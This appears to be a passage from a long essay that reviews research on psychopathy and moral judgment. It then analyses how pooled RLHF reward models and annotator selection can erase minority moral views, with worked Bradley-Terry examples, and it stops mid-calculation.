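In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) asked 109 imprisoned offenders to sort transgressions into moral and conventional ones. They told the offenders that exactly half belonged in each category, so that no one could look good any longer by condemning everything. The apparent deficit disappeared on this test, as the total psychopathy score did not predict how well people sorted the cases.

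In *Psychopaths and blame*, the philosopher Neil Levy objects that the new format also made the task easier, because knowing that half the items belong in each category helps people who have only noticed how others use the word "moral". In support, he cites the study's findings that intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in performance and that offenders with higher scores on the Affective facet did worse, even though the total score made no difference. Both sides may be partly right. Most psychopathic offenders seem able to work out how other people make the distinction, but those who lack empathy may find it harder to make it for themselves.

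### Sacrificing one person to save several

Blair's task covers acts that almost everyone condemns. Sacrificial dilemmas are harder, and Koenigs and colleagues had found that patients with ventromedial brain damage answered some of them unusually. Like these patients, psychopaths have shallow emotions and poor self-control, so researchers expected them to give similar answers.

Cima and colleagues tested this expectation in the Netherlands with 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men without convictions. The participants answered 21 of the dilemmas that the brain-damaged patients had seen. All three groups accepted impersonal harm more often than personal harm, and the groups did not differ reliably on either. Everyone also completed a questionnaire with items such as "How important is it to keep a promise to your friend?" The psychopaths again scored close to the other groups.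 Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong but do not care about it.

The first half of that conclusion is plausible but rests on 14 people, too few to rule out a moderate difference. In four of the eleven dilemmas where personal harm would benefit others, the psychopaths accepted the harm 20 to 40 percentage points more often. The second half has weaker support, because the dilemmas did not measure caring. The psychopaths' cortisol, a stress hormone, did not rise during a stressful task, but that test measured their own stress, not their concern for others. The men's crimes do not settle the matter either, because people without psychopathy also do things they call wrong. The non-psychopathic offenders gave ordinary answers too, and 35% of them had committed murder, compared with 29% of the psychopaths.

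Other studies had found that people high in psychopathy were more willing to sacrifice one person for several. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, thought the wording of the question might explain the conflicting results. They gave 102 French students ten dilemmas and asked two questions about each. In one dilemma, deadly fumes are approaching 53 hospital patients, and the ventilation system can divert the fumes to a room where a single patient is sleeping. The students said whether diverting the fumes was acceptable, which is a judgment, and whether they would do it, which is a choice.

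Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would make the sacrifice. Each additional ten points on the primary psychopathy scale raised the odds of this answer by about half, but had no reliable effect on whether students called the sacrifice acceptable. This is only tentative evidence that psychopathic traits affect what people would do without affecting what they judge acceptable. The students were ordinary young people, 91 of them women, and they only imagined making the choice. The result for choice was only modestly significant, and finding one significant effect and one non-significant effect is weaker evidence than showing directly that the two differ.

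The explanation also doesn't fit the study it was partly meant to explain. Tassy and colleagues write that the Dutch psychopaths answered normally because the researchers had asked for a moral judgment, but Cima and colleagues had asked "Would you X?", which is a question about choice. Kahane and colleagues (2015), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, found that people with higher primary psychopathy scores differed in judgment as well as choice. They chose the sacrifice more often (r = 0.29) and rated it as less wrong (r = −0.32).

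In a 2018 meta-analysis, Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgment, according to Hauser and colleagues. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) wrote that earlier, mixed findings had suggested a "puzzling dissociation" between normal moral knowledge and abnormally immoral behavior. The small average relationship might mean that moral judgment in psychopathy is close to normal, or that each answer to a dilemma combines several differences.

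### The CNI model

The second possibility is likely, because choosing to sacrifice one person can reflect concern for the larger group, weak concern about killing, or a readiness to act.

Gawronski and Ng review 67 studies, with 16,532 participants, that separate these three influences. The studies use the CNI model, in which C stands for sensitivity to consequences, N for sensitivity to moral norms and I for a general preference for inaction. The model needs four versions of every dilemma. In one set, the participant directs a hospital where a student has caught a contagious virus:

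1. A medicine would stop the virus from spreading but would kill the student, who has an immune deficiency. The virus kills children and old people.
2. The medicine would again kill the student, but the virus only causes stomach cramps.
3. The student will die unless she leaves quarantine for treatment at home, which could spread the virus. The virus only causes cramps in other people.
4. The student will again die unless she leaves, but the virus kills children and old people.

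In versions 1 and 2, a norm against killing forbids the director to act. In versions 3 and 4, a norm in favour of saving lives requires the director to act. Acting does more good than harm in versions 1 and 3, and more harm than good in versions 2 and 4.

The model describes each answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, the answer follows the consequences. If it does not, it follows the norm with probability N. If it follows neither, the participant chooses inaction with probability I and action otherwise. In version 1, which has the structure of a standard sacrificial dilemma, the probability of acting is therefore

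P(act) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Suppose one participant has C = 0.25, N = 0.60 and I = 0.50. A second has weaker concern for consequences and much weaker concern for norms, with C = 0.20, N = 0.20 and I = 0.45. The model predicts that they will choose to act this often:

| Version | Norm | Acting does more | First participant | Second participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forbids acting | Good | 40% | 55% |
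| 2 | Forbids acting | Harm | 15% | 35% |
| 3 | Requires acting | Good | 85% | 71% |
| 4 | Requires acting | Harm | 60% | 51% |

In version 2, the second participant is also more than twice as likely to kill the student to spare other people stomach cramps. A researcher who used only version 1 would miss this and wrongly call that participant more utilitarian.

Researchers calculate the three numbers from such percentages. Only the consequences change from version 2 to version 1, so the rise in willingness to act gives C, which is 0.25 for the first participant and 0.20 for the second. Only the norm changes from version 2 to version 4, and the first participant's willingness rises by 45 percentage points. N is that rise as a share of the answers that consequences don't decide, which is 45/75, or 0.60. The same calculation gives 16/80, or 0.20, for the second participant. Real answers are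 noisier, so researchers search for the values of C, N and I that best fit all of them.

Gawronski and Ng combined the studies that had also measured psychopathy. People with higher scores were much less sensitive to norms (r = −0.45, 95% interval −0.53 to −0.37). They were also slightly less sensitive to consequences (r = −0.15) and had a slightly weaker preference for inaction (r = −0.16). Psychopathy thus accounted for about a fifth of the variation in sensitivity to norms but only about 2% of the variation in sensitivity to consequences. If people high in psychopathy accept more sacrifices, it is mainly because they give less weight to the rule against harm.

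The finding about norms has held up well. It appears both when researchers ask what is acceptable and when they ask what participants would do, so it does not support the view that psychopathy changes choices but leaves judgment normal. A person's sensitivity to norms is also fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.84 between tests one month apart. The finding of weaker sensitivity to consequences is less certain, since several studies did not find it.

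These studies measured psychopathy with questionnaires in students, online workers and other volunteers, not with the PCL-R in prisoners. Inattention could also exaggerate the results. Participants who click at random will show almost no sensitivity to norms or consequences, and random clicking can raise their psychopathy scores when most attentive people score low.

### Do other measures agree?

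Wu and colleagues' study of alexithymia also measured psychopathy, and its results support the main finding. People with more primary psychopathy rejected harm less consistently but were no more or less concerned with outcomes. People with more secondary psychopathy also rejected harm less, and their answers unexpectedly depended somewhat more on outcomes. The study's method has no equivalent of the I measure, so it cannot distinguish weak concern about harm from a readiness to act. Results from both methods still suggest a weaker aversion to harm, but they differ on concern for the greater good.

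In *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, Cacace, Simons-Rudolph and Dubljević (2022) asked 825 American students directly, without using dilemmas, what matters to them when they decide whether something is moral, such as people's intentions, respect for norms, or the resulting happiness and suffering. Students with more psychopathic traits gave slightly less importance to consequences (β = −0.10) and to people's character and intentions (β = −0.12). The importance they gave to norms did not differ reliably. These small effects give no sign of a hidden commitment to the greater good. The method also matters, because people who break norms more readily in dilemmas may still say that norms are important.

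### Knowing what society thinks

A person might be insensitive to a norm because they don't know it exists, or because they know it and reject it. To separate these explanations, one study in Gawronski and Ng's review asked some participants whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would. If people high in psychopathy knew the norms but rejected them, their answers would be unusual only when they were asked for their own view.

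Sensitivity to norms varied with psychopathy in both groups, which suggests that people high in psychopathy partly misjudge what society thinks and partly hold different standards of their own. The difference in preference for inaction seemed to come from personal standards alone, while the difference in sensitivity to consequences seemed to come mainly from a different understanding of society's views. Inattentive participants would answer both questions badly, however, so the study may exaggerate how much people high in psychopathy misunderstand those views. Even so, it is too simple to say that the people in these samples know what society thinks but don't care.

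Moral knowledge in psychopathy may also be better for some wrongs than for others. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) separated two kinds of harm that standard dilemmas mix together. Psychopathy affected participants' judgments about frightening people but had little effect on their judgments about physically injuring them. Cardinale and Marsh argue that people can answer most dilemmas by reasoning from abstract principles, but that this works badly when the wrong consists in another person's distress. The rule against injuring people is explicit and familiar, whereas it is easier to see why a threat that causes no injury is wrong if you feel some of the victim's fear.

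Age might also matter. *Do juvenile offenders have different morals?*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes a wider range of unusual moral reasoning in young offenders with psychopathic traits than researchers have found in adults. The adults may have matured or become better at giving socially desirable answers.

### Facets that pull in different directions

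A total score can hide differences between people who reach it in different ways. Hauser and colleagues looked for such differences among 60 male offenders in German prisons and forensic hospitals, whose PCL-R scores ranged from 4 to almost 38. The men judged how acceptable the sacrifice in each dilemma was and how likely they would be to make it. After some dilemmas they also saw emotional faces, and in one condition they had to say which emotion they had probably caused in the victim.

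The men's total scores were not reliably related to their answers. In an analysis of all four facets together, men with higher Interpersonal scores were more willing to make the sacrifice (β = 0.29). Men with higher Affective scores were less willing (β = −0.44) and also judged it less acceptable (β = −0.48). The Affective result is surprising because men with less remorse and empathy gave more rule-abiding answers. One possible explanation is that someone who cares little about the five people in danger has little reason to help them.

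The pattern needs confirmation in a larger group. The Interpersonal and Affective scores were strongly correlated (r = 0.64), and adjusting two such measures for each other can push their estimated effects in opposite directions. Before the adjustment, Affective scores were much more weakly related to the men's answers. The Interpersonal facet's estimated effects on choices and judgments, 0.29 and 0.25, are also nearly the same, though Hauser and colleagues present the facet as affecting only choices because the estimates fall on either side of the threshold for significance. The direction of the Affective result also fits poorly with the CNI research, in which the interpersonal and affective traits were most closely linked to weak sensitivity to norms.

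*Psychopathy Subgroups* (Graupman, Miller and Kosson, 2025) notes that researchers generally agree that people with psychopathic traits differ greatly from one another, but agree little about the nature of the subtypes. Differences in how earlier studies chose their participants add to the confusion. A finding about "psychopaths" may therefore describe a mixture of people whose moral judgments differ for different reasons.

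### What a dataset of stated judgments can reveal

Suppose an annotator high in psychopathy compares the two answers about the promise and the flood shelter. The annotator will probably choose the same answer as many other people, so the training data will contain one more ordinary vote. The annotator may sincerely believe that people should keep their promises and still break promises without hesitation.

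Developers could learn more from many answers by the same person, if they recorded who gave each answer and varied norms and consequences separately. Someone who repeatedly accepted harm that achieved nothing would stand out. Ordinary comparison data seldom allow this, because annotators judge whatever responses a model happens to produce. Even well-designed questions would identify weak sensitivity to norms, not psychopathy itself. Most of the variation in that sensitivity has other sources, and psychopathy is rare, so most people the questions picked out would probably not have it.

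The annotation task itself may make the difference harder to see. Hauser and colleagues describe research in which people high in psychopathy understood another person's perspective when a task told them to consider it but, unlike most people, did not do so spontaneously. An annotator asked to choose the more considerate of two answers is also being prompted to consider someone's perspective, so the choice may not show whether they would do so unprompted, for example by remembering to ask a friend how a house move went. The same review cites evidence that people high in psychopathy find moral conflicts less unpleasant than others do, but a choice between A and B does not record how unpleasant it was to make.

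Stated judgments are an imperfect guide to anyone's conduct. In the studies that Gawronski and Ng combined, participants in general were less sensitive to norms when they said what they would do than when they said what was acceptable. People with psychopathy may have a wider gap between judgment and conduct, and more practice in hiding it. A reward model trained on such a person's answers could predict fairly accurately what the person would call right, but those answers would contain no information about whether the person would do it when nobody was watching, or would come to care about it after reflection.

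## What a single reward score does to a rare moral judgment

Annotators whose moral judgments differ from the majority's affect the pooled reward, though often very little. Two examples with invented numbers show how much. Both assume that each annotator makes one comparison and that the annotators are representative of the population, though in practice they may not be.

The examples use the Bradley-Terry formula in reverse. If A wins a share p of its comparisons with B, the fitted gap between their scores is

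gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

The gap grows without limit as p approaches 100%.

### Example 1: a small minority that disagrees

In the flood-shelter question, suppose that 96% of annotators lean towards keeping the promise (answer A) and choose it with probability 0.9. The other 4% give a stranger's need the same weight as a friend's. They choose driving for the shelter (answer B) with probability 0.9, and therefore A with probability 0.1. A's overall share of the votes is

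0.96 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.868

The pooled gap is ln(0.868/0.132), or 1.88. Without the minority, it would be ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. The reward model would learn the same gap from a population in which everybody chose A with probability 0.868, as with the hundred annotators in the earlier example.

The pooled gap also fits the majority much better than the minority. A reward model fitted to the majority alone would have a gap of 2.20, which is 0.31 from the pooled gap, while one fitted to the minority alone would have a gap of −2.20, which is 4.08 from it.

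Any rule that gives each person one vote would favor A here, so A's win is not unfair in itself. But the score no longer contains any sign of the minority, and the next stage of training can remove the minority's answer too.

### How training magnifies the gap

Developers use the scores to adjust the language model, but they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because a system that chases the score without limit learns to exploit its flaws. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use a known formula for the result of training that fully succeeds. It multiplies the starting model's odds of giving A rather than B by

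exp(gap / β)

Here β is the weight of the penalty. It is unrelated to the β in Boltzmann rationality, which measures how reliably a person chooses. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the gap of 1.88 from Example 1 has these effects:

| β | Factor | How often the trained system gives B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 13% of the time |
| 0.5 | 43 | 2.3% of the time |
| 0.1 | About 150 million | About once in 150 million answers |

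At β = 1, the system gives B exactly as often as annotators chose it. With a weaker penalty, it almost never gives B. Xiao and colleagues tested all three values and call the extreme case preference collapse. This collapse can happen even when the reward model has no errors. With no penalty, a split of 51% to 49% is enough for the system to give the majority's answer every time.

The starting model also affects how often B appears after training. If it already gives A nine times as often as B, B's share after training is under 2% even at β = 1. When Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of answers from a small Llama model, the starting model's preference for one answer over the other was often close to 0 or 100%, possibly because the answers differed in length. A rare judgment can therefore disappear for reasons that have little to do with the annotators' choices.

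The formula describes an ideal end point, and developers can soften the effect by stopping training early. But even a system that preserved the 13% would not serve the minority very well. It would give B to a random 13% of the people who asked, most of whom would prefer A, and A to most of the people who prefer B.

Developers often discard the minority's votes before they fit any scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent systems reduce several annotators' choices to a single majority label. If three randomly chosen annotators judged each copy of the comparison in Example 1, A would win the vote 95% of the time. The score gap would rise from 1.88 to 2.99, which is larger than it would be if the minority did not exist and each annotator's choice counted separately.

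### Example 2: a strong minority and a mild majority

The minority in Example 1 was as consistent as the majority. Suppose instead that a user asks whether a youth club should take money from a company that treats animals cruelly. Answer A says to take it, and answer B says to refuse. Most annotators, 92%, are almost indifferent and choose A with probability 0.55. The other 8% choose B with probability 0.99. A's share is

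0.92 × 0.55 + 0.08 × 0.01 = 0.507

so the pooled reward narrowly favors taking the money. Another method would be to work out the score gap for each group separately and then add the gaps in proportion to the groups' sizes. The majority's gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20 in favor of A. The minority's is ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.60 in favor of B.

For A: 0.92 × 0.20 = 0.18

For B: 0.08 × 4.60 = 0.37

When the gaps are added, B wins by about two to one. The pooled comparison gives a different result because a vote can count only so much, however strong the preference behind it. If the minority went from choosing B 99% of the time to always choosing it, A's share of the pooled votes would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The minority would have to grow to about 9.3% of annotators for B to win the pooled comparison, but 4.2% is enough when the gaps are added.

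*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that this is a general tendency. Under certain assumptions about the data, pooling produces a weighted average of people's values in which each person's weight depends on the variance of their choices, so people who are nearly certain count for far less than people who are unsure. On the donation question, the variance is 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.25, for someone in the majority and 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, for someone in the minority.

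The proposed fix keeps a single pooled reward but changes how developers fit it. In tests with simulated people, it cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. But it relies on people's values being spread symmetrically around the average. In Example 2 they are not, and the method would still choose A because A wins more than half the votes.

### What adding up strengths assumes

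Adding the score gaps treats people who choose more consistently as if they care more. Each gap is the product of how much better a person thinks one answer is and how sensitive their choices are to that difference, and comparisons reveal only the product. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) therefore assumes that everyone's choices are equally sensitive. Without this assumption, the 8% might have no more at stake than anyone else, but make choices that are 23 times as sensitive.

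This doubt is serious for atypical moral psychologies. The autistic participants in Hu and colleagues' experiment refused money from a bad cause far more often than the controls did. They might have cared more about the animals, or cared the same amount and followed a rule more strictly, and both would look the same in comparison data. Brodkey and colleagues note that perfectly consistent choices don't show how strongly a person feels. Yet an annotator who never wavered would have an infinite gap and would outvote everybody else, so any workable version of the method needs a limit on strength.

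Sometimes we can tell who has more at stake without studying how consistent people's choices are. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Training on all users' pooled feedback makes the assistant mention the grants less, which saves most users a few seconds but may leave others unable to afford college.

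Strong preferences can also be bad. The same arithmetic would help an 8% minority who badly wanted some group to suffer, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Example 2 shows that the strength of people's preferences has almost no effect on the pooled result, but it does not show that the side with stronger preferences should win.

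### Pooling as a Borda count

With two answers, the pooled reward favors whichever wins more comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that with three or more, it ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting method. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a reward model's scores rank answers in the same order as their average win rates in the data. Training adjusts each answer's score until the model's predicted average win rate for that answer equals the actual one. An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate, so it must also have a higher actual win rate. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give every answer any score.

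*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people choosing a color. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. If everyone compares every pair, red wins seven times, blue six and green two. The pooled reward therefore favors red, although most people rank blue first. Removing green, which nobody ranks first, would change the winner to blue, which beats red by three votes to two.

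A Borda count favors answers that many people find acceptable over answers that divide them. This can protect a minority, as it does here, where the two people who rank blue last avoid getting it. But it lowers the score of an answer that a few people think morally required and most find strange. The outcome also depends on which answers a model generates for comparison. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same advice, and Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-copies of one answer can change the scores of the others.

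### How much satisfaction the method can lose

Ignoring the strength of people's preferences can make a system worse for people on average, not only for minorities. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that each person gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each answer. An alignment method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best possible system's average utility to that of the system the method produces, so a distortion of 1 means that no utility is lost.

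Let s be the sharpness of people's choices, which Gölz and colleagues assume is the same for everyone. If each person makes one comparison, then no method, however many people take part, can guarantee a distortion lower than

(s / 2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

At s = 5, a person prefers a perfect answer to a worthless one 99.3% of the time, and the formula gives about 2.5.

The proof uses a population much like the one in Example 2. Suppose a question has many possible answers. One of them, X, has a utility of 1 for a fifth of the people, who get nothing from any other answer. The remaining four fifths get nothing from X and 0.1 from each of the others. At s = 5, the minority choose X over another answer 99.3% of the time and the majority choose it 38% of the time, so X wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The other answers also split their comparisons evenly with one another,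 so the data contain no sign that X is special. But X has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for every other answer.

Pooling can do worse than this unavoidable minimum. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most the square of the formula, or about 6.4 at s = 5, if training doesn't penalize moving away from the starting model. With such a penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially with s. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a system to do at least as well as any rival system in direct comparisons, and it achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee. These are worst cases, and ordinary losses may be far smaller. The numbers also depend on comparing utilities between people, which is open to doubt.

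Gölz and colleagues describe the pooled reward as the utility of a "mythical user", the single person whose preferences would best explain everyone's choices. Those preferences may not match any real person's.

### The impossibility theorem

Distortion concerns the average person. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, ask how far a system trained on one pooled reward must fall short for a particular group. They compare it with a system trained on that group's preferences alone, and call the difference in reward, as the group would score it, the alignment gap. Their theorem says that

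alignment gap ≥ K × ε × (1 − η) / β²

In this formula, η is the group's share of the population, β is again the weight of the penalty, and ε measures how much more distinctive the group's preferences are than those of other groups. K combines several constants that describe the reward model and the trained system.

In Example 1, ε is the difference between the two groups' probabilities of choosing A, which is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. ε × (1 − η) is 0.8 × 0.96, or about 0.77, for the minority and 0.8 × 0.04, or about 0.03, for the majority. The smallest possible loss is therefore 24 times as large for the minority. More data would not reduce this loss, because it comes from averaging the groups and not from measuring them badly.

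Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it is less surprising than that name suggests, because no single system can be ideal for two groups that want different things. The theorem does not establish how the groups should share the unavoidable loss. It also assumes a simple reward model, whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features of an answer.

Their experiments are more worrying, because they show minorities losing more than necessary. In one, 80% of simulated annotators wanted film reviews to be positive and did not care about length, while 20% wanted short reviews and did not care about sentiment. A short, positive review would have satisfied everyone. The system trained on the pooled reward wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

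In another experiment, the researchers used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different preferences. They varied the sizes of the groups and measured how often the pooled reward model picked each group's preferred answer.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

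When one group was twice as large as the other, the model already predicted the smaller group's choices no better than chance. At ten to one, it was wrong more often than right. Real people with an atypical moral psychology agree with the majority on most questions, so the model's overall accuracy for them would probably be higher, but it could be just as low on the questions where they differ. The remedy named in the paper's title trains the system to do as well as possible for the worst-served group.

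### When a split looks like a consensus

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that real reward models often fail to reflect disagreement between people, although in theory an even split should produce a small gap between two answers' pooled rewards. The researchers obtained individual annotators' choices for two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, for which only combined labels had previously been published. Annotators clearly disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

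The researchers trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 new examples from each. On MultiPref, a model trained on combined labels gave the higher-scoring answer an average probability of 0.786 when annotators had agreed and 0.798 when they had disagreed. The model was most confident about the most divisive pairs, where annotators on both sides had strong preferences, with an average of 0.820. Training on every annotator's choice instead made the model less confident about all of these pairs, but its averages were still nearly the same for agreement (0.669) and disagreement (0.663). On HelpSteer2, the models were slightly less confident about divisive pairs.

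Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small score gap could identify the pairs of answers that divided people. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection, the Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. This is probably because a reward model learns which features usually make an answer popular and scores new answers by those features, whether or not people would agree about those answers. The Borda proof instead allows every answer its own separate score, so it makes pooled rewards look more informative than they are in practice.

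Replacing annotators with an AI judge does not solve the problem. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner about as often when people disagreed (74% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%).

Most of these disagreements were not moral. In a sample the researchers examined by hand, length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Others concerned formatting, unclear requests, or when and how an assistant should refuse. The study shows that reward models can hide real disagreement, but it does not measure how often they hide moral disagreement.

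Reward models that output a range of scores for each answer did better, reaching 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, but this is still far from reliable detection. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds separate labels of answer quality because comparisons alone do not determine both the average and the spread of the scores.

### The case for pooling

Developers have good reasons to pool people's choices anyway. They can train a reward model on a list of chosen and rejected answers without recording who chose what, asking the same person twice, or deciding which groups exist. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that methods designed to preserve differences between people have not yet reached widely available models, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that some of the theory behind the alternatives is not yet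 settled practice.

Pooled scores are also more stable. With 1,000 comparisons in Example 1, the standard error of A's overall share would be about 1 percentage point. Only 40 of those comparisons would come from the minority, and an estimate from those alone would have a standard error of about 5 points. The cap on each vote, which hurts the minority in Example 2, also stops a few fanatical or careless annotators from dominating the score.

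Pooling gives the right result when people's differences behave like random noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled reward ranks answers by their average utility if individual deviations from the average are independent of one another and follow the same pattern for every answer. These conditions may roughly hold for small differences in taste, but they don't hold for a group that differs from others only on particular questions, as autistic adults in several studies did when they judged accidental harm.

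Borda counts also never rank one answer below another that everybody likes less, according to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). Halpern and colleagues caution that real reward models can break even this rule, because changing the score of one answer also changes the scores of others.

The best argument for pooling is that many dissenting votes are mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 involved an error in an answer, which some annotators may have missed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of how people label hateful and offensive posts, criticises majority labels but concedes that when three people label a post, a two-to-one split could mean that one of them misread it.

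In Example 1, B receives 13.2% of all votes. The minority contributes 3.6 percentage points of this, and people who usually choose A contribute the other 9.6. A developer who treated every vote for B as a sign of a different moral view would be wrong 73% of the time.

A second answer from the same person changes this. If people's repeated choices are independent, someone who chooses B twice has a 77% chance of belonging to the minority, and someone who chooses it three times has a 97% chance. Halpern and colleagues report more generally that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out which types of people a population contains and how common they are. To use this result, developers would have to record which choices came from the same person.

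## What an annotator's judgment counts as, and who is screened out

Developers who record who made each choice can identify annotators who keep disagreeing with the others. They then have to decide whether to drop these annotators, give their judgments less weight, or treat them like anybody else. The answer depends on why the developers wanted human judgments.

Coyne distinguishes three reasons for using annotators' judgments. On the extension account, annotators apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. On the evidence account, annotators help the designers find out facts, such as whether an answer is true or whether the public would find it offensive. On the authority account, annotators have some right to decide how the system behaves, because they represent the wider population.

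Suppose two annotators, Daniel and Ruth, rate whether an assistant's answers are harmful. Daniel has little empathy, and Ruth is unusually scrupulous. In one answer, the assistant helps a user plan a prank that will terrify a flatmate without injuring him. Most annotators call this harmful, but Daniel does not. In another, the assistant writes a polite but false excuse for missing a party. Ruth calls this harmful, though most annotators see no harm.

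### Extending the designers' judgment

If the designers agree with the majority about the prank and the excuse, the extension account implies that Daniel and Ruth are mistaken. The designers can overrule them freely, and should remove either one for diverging too often. On this account, annotators' own morals do not matter, only how well they predict what the designers would say. Ruth could keep her job by setting her own view aside and asking whether the company would object to the excuse.

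This is not unfair to Ruth, since nobody told her that her own opinion would count. But a company that selects annotators this way cannot claim that its system reflects the public's values. Coyne calls such a mismatch misattribution and warns that it can make a company seem less responsible for its system's behavior than it is.

### Annotators as witnesses

On the evidence account, an annotator's judgment should count according to how reliable it is on the question asked. If annotators make independent errors, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct, the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is

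weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose most annotators are right 90% of the time about whether a prank would frighten someone, but Daniel is right only 60% of the time. Their answers get a weight of 2.20 and his get 0.41, less than a fifth as much. He may still be as accurate as they are about whether the prank would injure the flatmate, since psychopathy affects judgments about causing fear much more than judgments about physical harm. If so, his weight on that question should equal theirs. If Ruth is right 95% of the time about whether a statement is false, her weight on that question is 2.94, a third more than that of someone who is right 90% of the time. The evidence account therefore gives no reason to drop either of them altogether.

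But calculating these weights requires knowing the right answers. Developers can check whether a message contains a falsehood, but they have no answer key for whether a polite lie is wrong. They usually measure agreement with other annotators instead. This would give Ruth a low weight just because she is unusual, even if polite lies are wrong and she is the most reliable annotator on that question.

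Developers might instead want to know what the public thinks. They could ask annotators to predict other people's reactions, which Ruth may do well even though she disagrees with them. Or they could ask a representative sample for its own views. Daniel and Ruth then belong in the sample, and removing them would make the estimate worse. Coyne adds that developers should keep the percentages in this case. If 4% of people object to the excuse, developers should record that figure rather than label the excuse "harmless".

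### Annotators as representatives

On the authority account, Daniel and Ruth count because they are members of the public, and each gets an equal say. Coyne compares the annotators to a "mini-legislature". No annotator has authority alone, but a random, representative group can have it if the company also agrees to be bound by the group's decisions. Checking annotators against the designers' answers, or against one another, makes no sense on this account, because removing those who disagree would leave a group that no longer represents the public.

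Annotators have discretion, but they must express a reasonable view of harmfulness. Daniel's opinion that a prank is harmless if nobody gets hurt probably qualifies, but clicking at random doesn't, because it expresses no view. Whether anyone should lose their say because of what they want is a question about standing.

Random selection also doesn't ensure that people with rare psychologies take part. If 1.2% of the public would count as psychopathic on the PCL-R, a random group of 40 has a 62% chance of including none of them. Coyne notes that some people think small minorities should have influence even when their numbers would not ordinarily give them any. That would require selecting some members deliberately.

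### Choosing an account

Coyne recommends different accounts for different questions. Extension suits an assistant's tone, since companies can reasonably decide that themselves. Evidence suits factual accuracy and what a community finds offensive, while authority suits political controversies, such as whether an assistant should take a position on a disputed election.

For moral questions, the choice depends partly on whether they have answers independent of what anyone believes. If they do, annotators are witnesses, and an unusual witness may see something that others miss. If reasonable people will always disagree and nothing settles the matter, only extension and authority remain. Extension keeps responsibility clearly with the company, but gives a few designers power over everyone else. Authority is more democratic and protects Ruth from being removed, but she can still be outvoted.

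Mixing the accounts can defeat the purpose of collecting judgments. Coyne argues that extension and authority are inconsistent, because selecting people who agree with the designers destroys the independence that gives representatives their authority. Annotators also need to know which account applies. InstructGPT's annotators had instructions to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but the instructions didn't specify whether to use the company's standards, the public's or their own. Ruth and a colleague who shared all her values could therefore understand the job differently and give different answers.

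### Screening for agreement

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI screened annotators for InstructGPT. The researchers compared candidates' judgments with their own on which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. They also scored candidates' written responses to sensitive prompts on a scale of 1 to 7, and asked which topics or cultural groups candidates felt able to judge. They made the final choice subjectively, with soft cutoffs of 75% for agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written responses.

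A few unusual views could be enough to fail a test like this. Suppose Ruth agrees with the researchers 80% of the time on ordinary questions, as a typical candidate does, but only 20% of the time on questions where her scruples matter. If those questions make up a share x of the test, her overall agreement is

0.8 × (1 − x) + 0.2 × x = 0.8 − 0.6x

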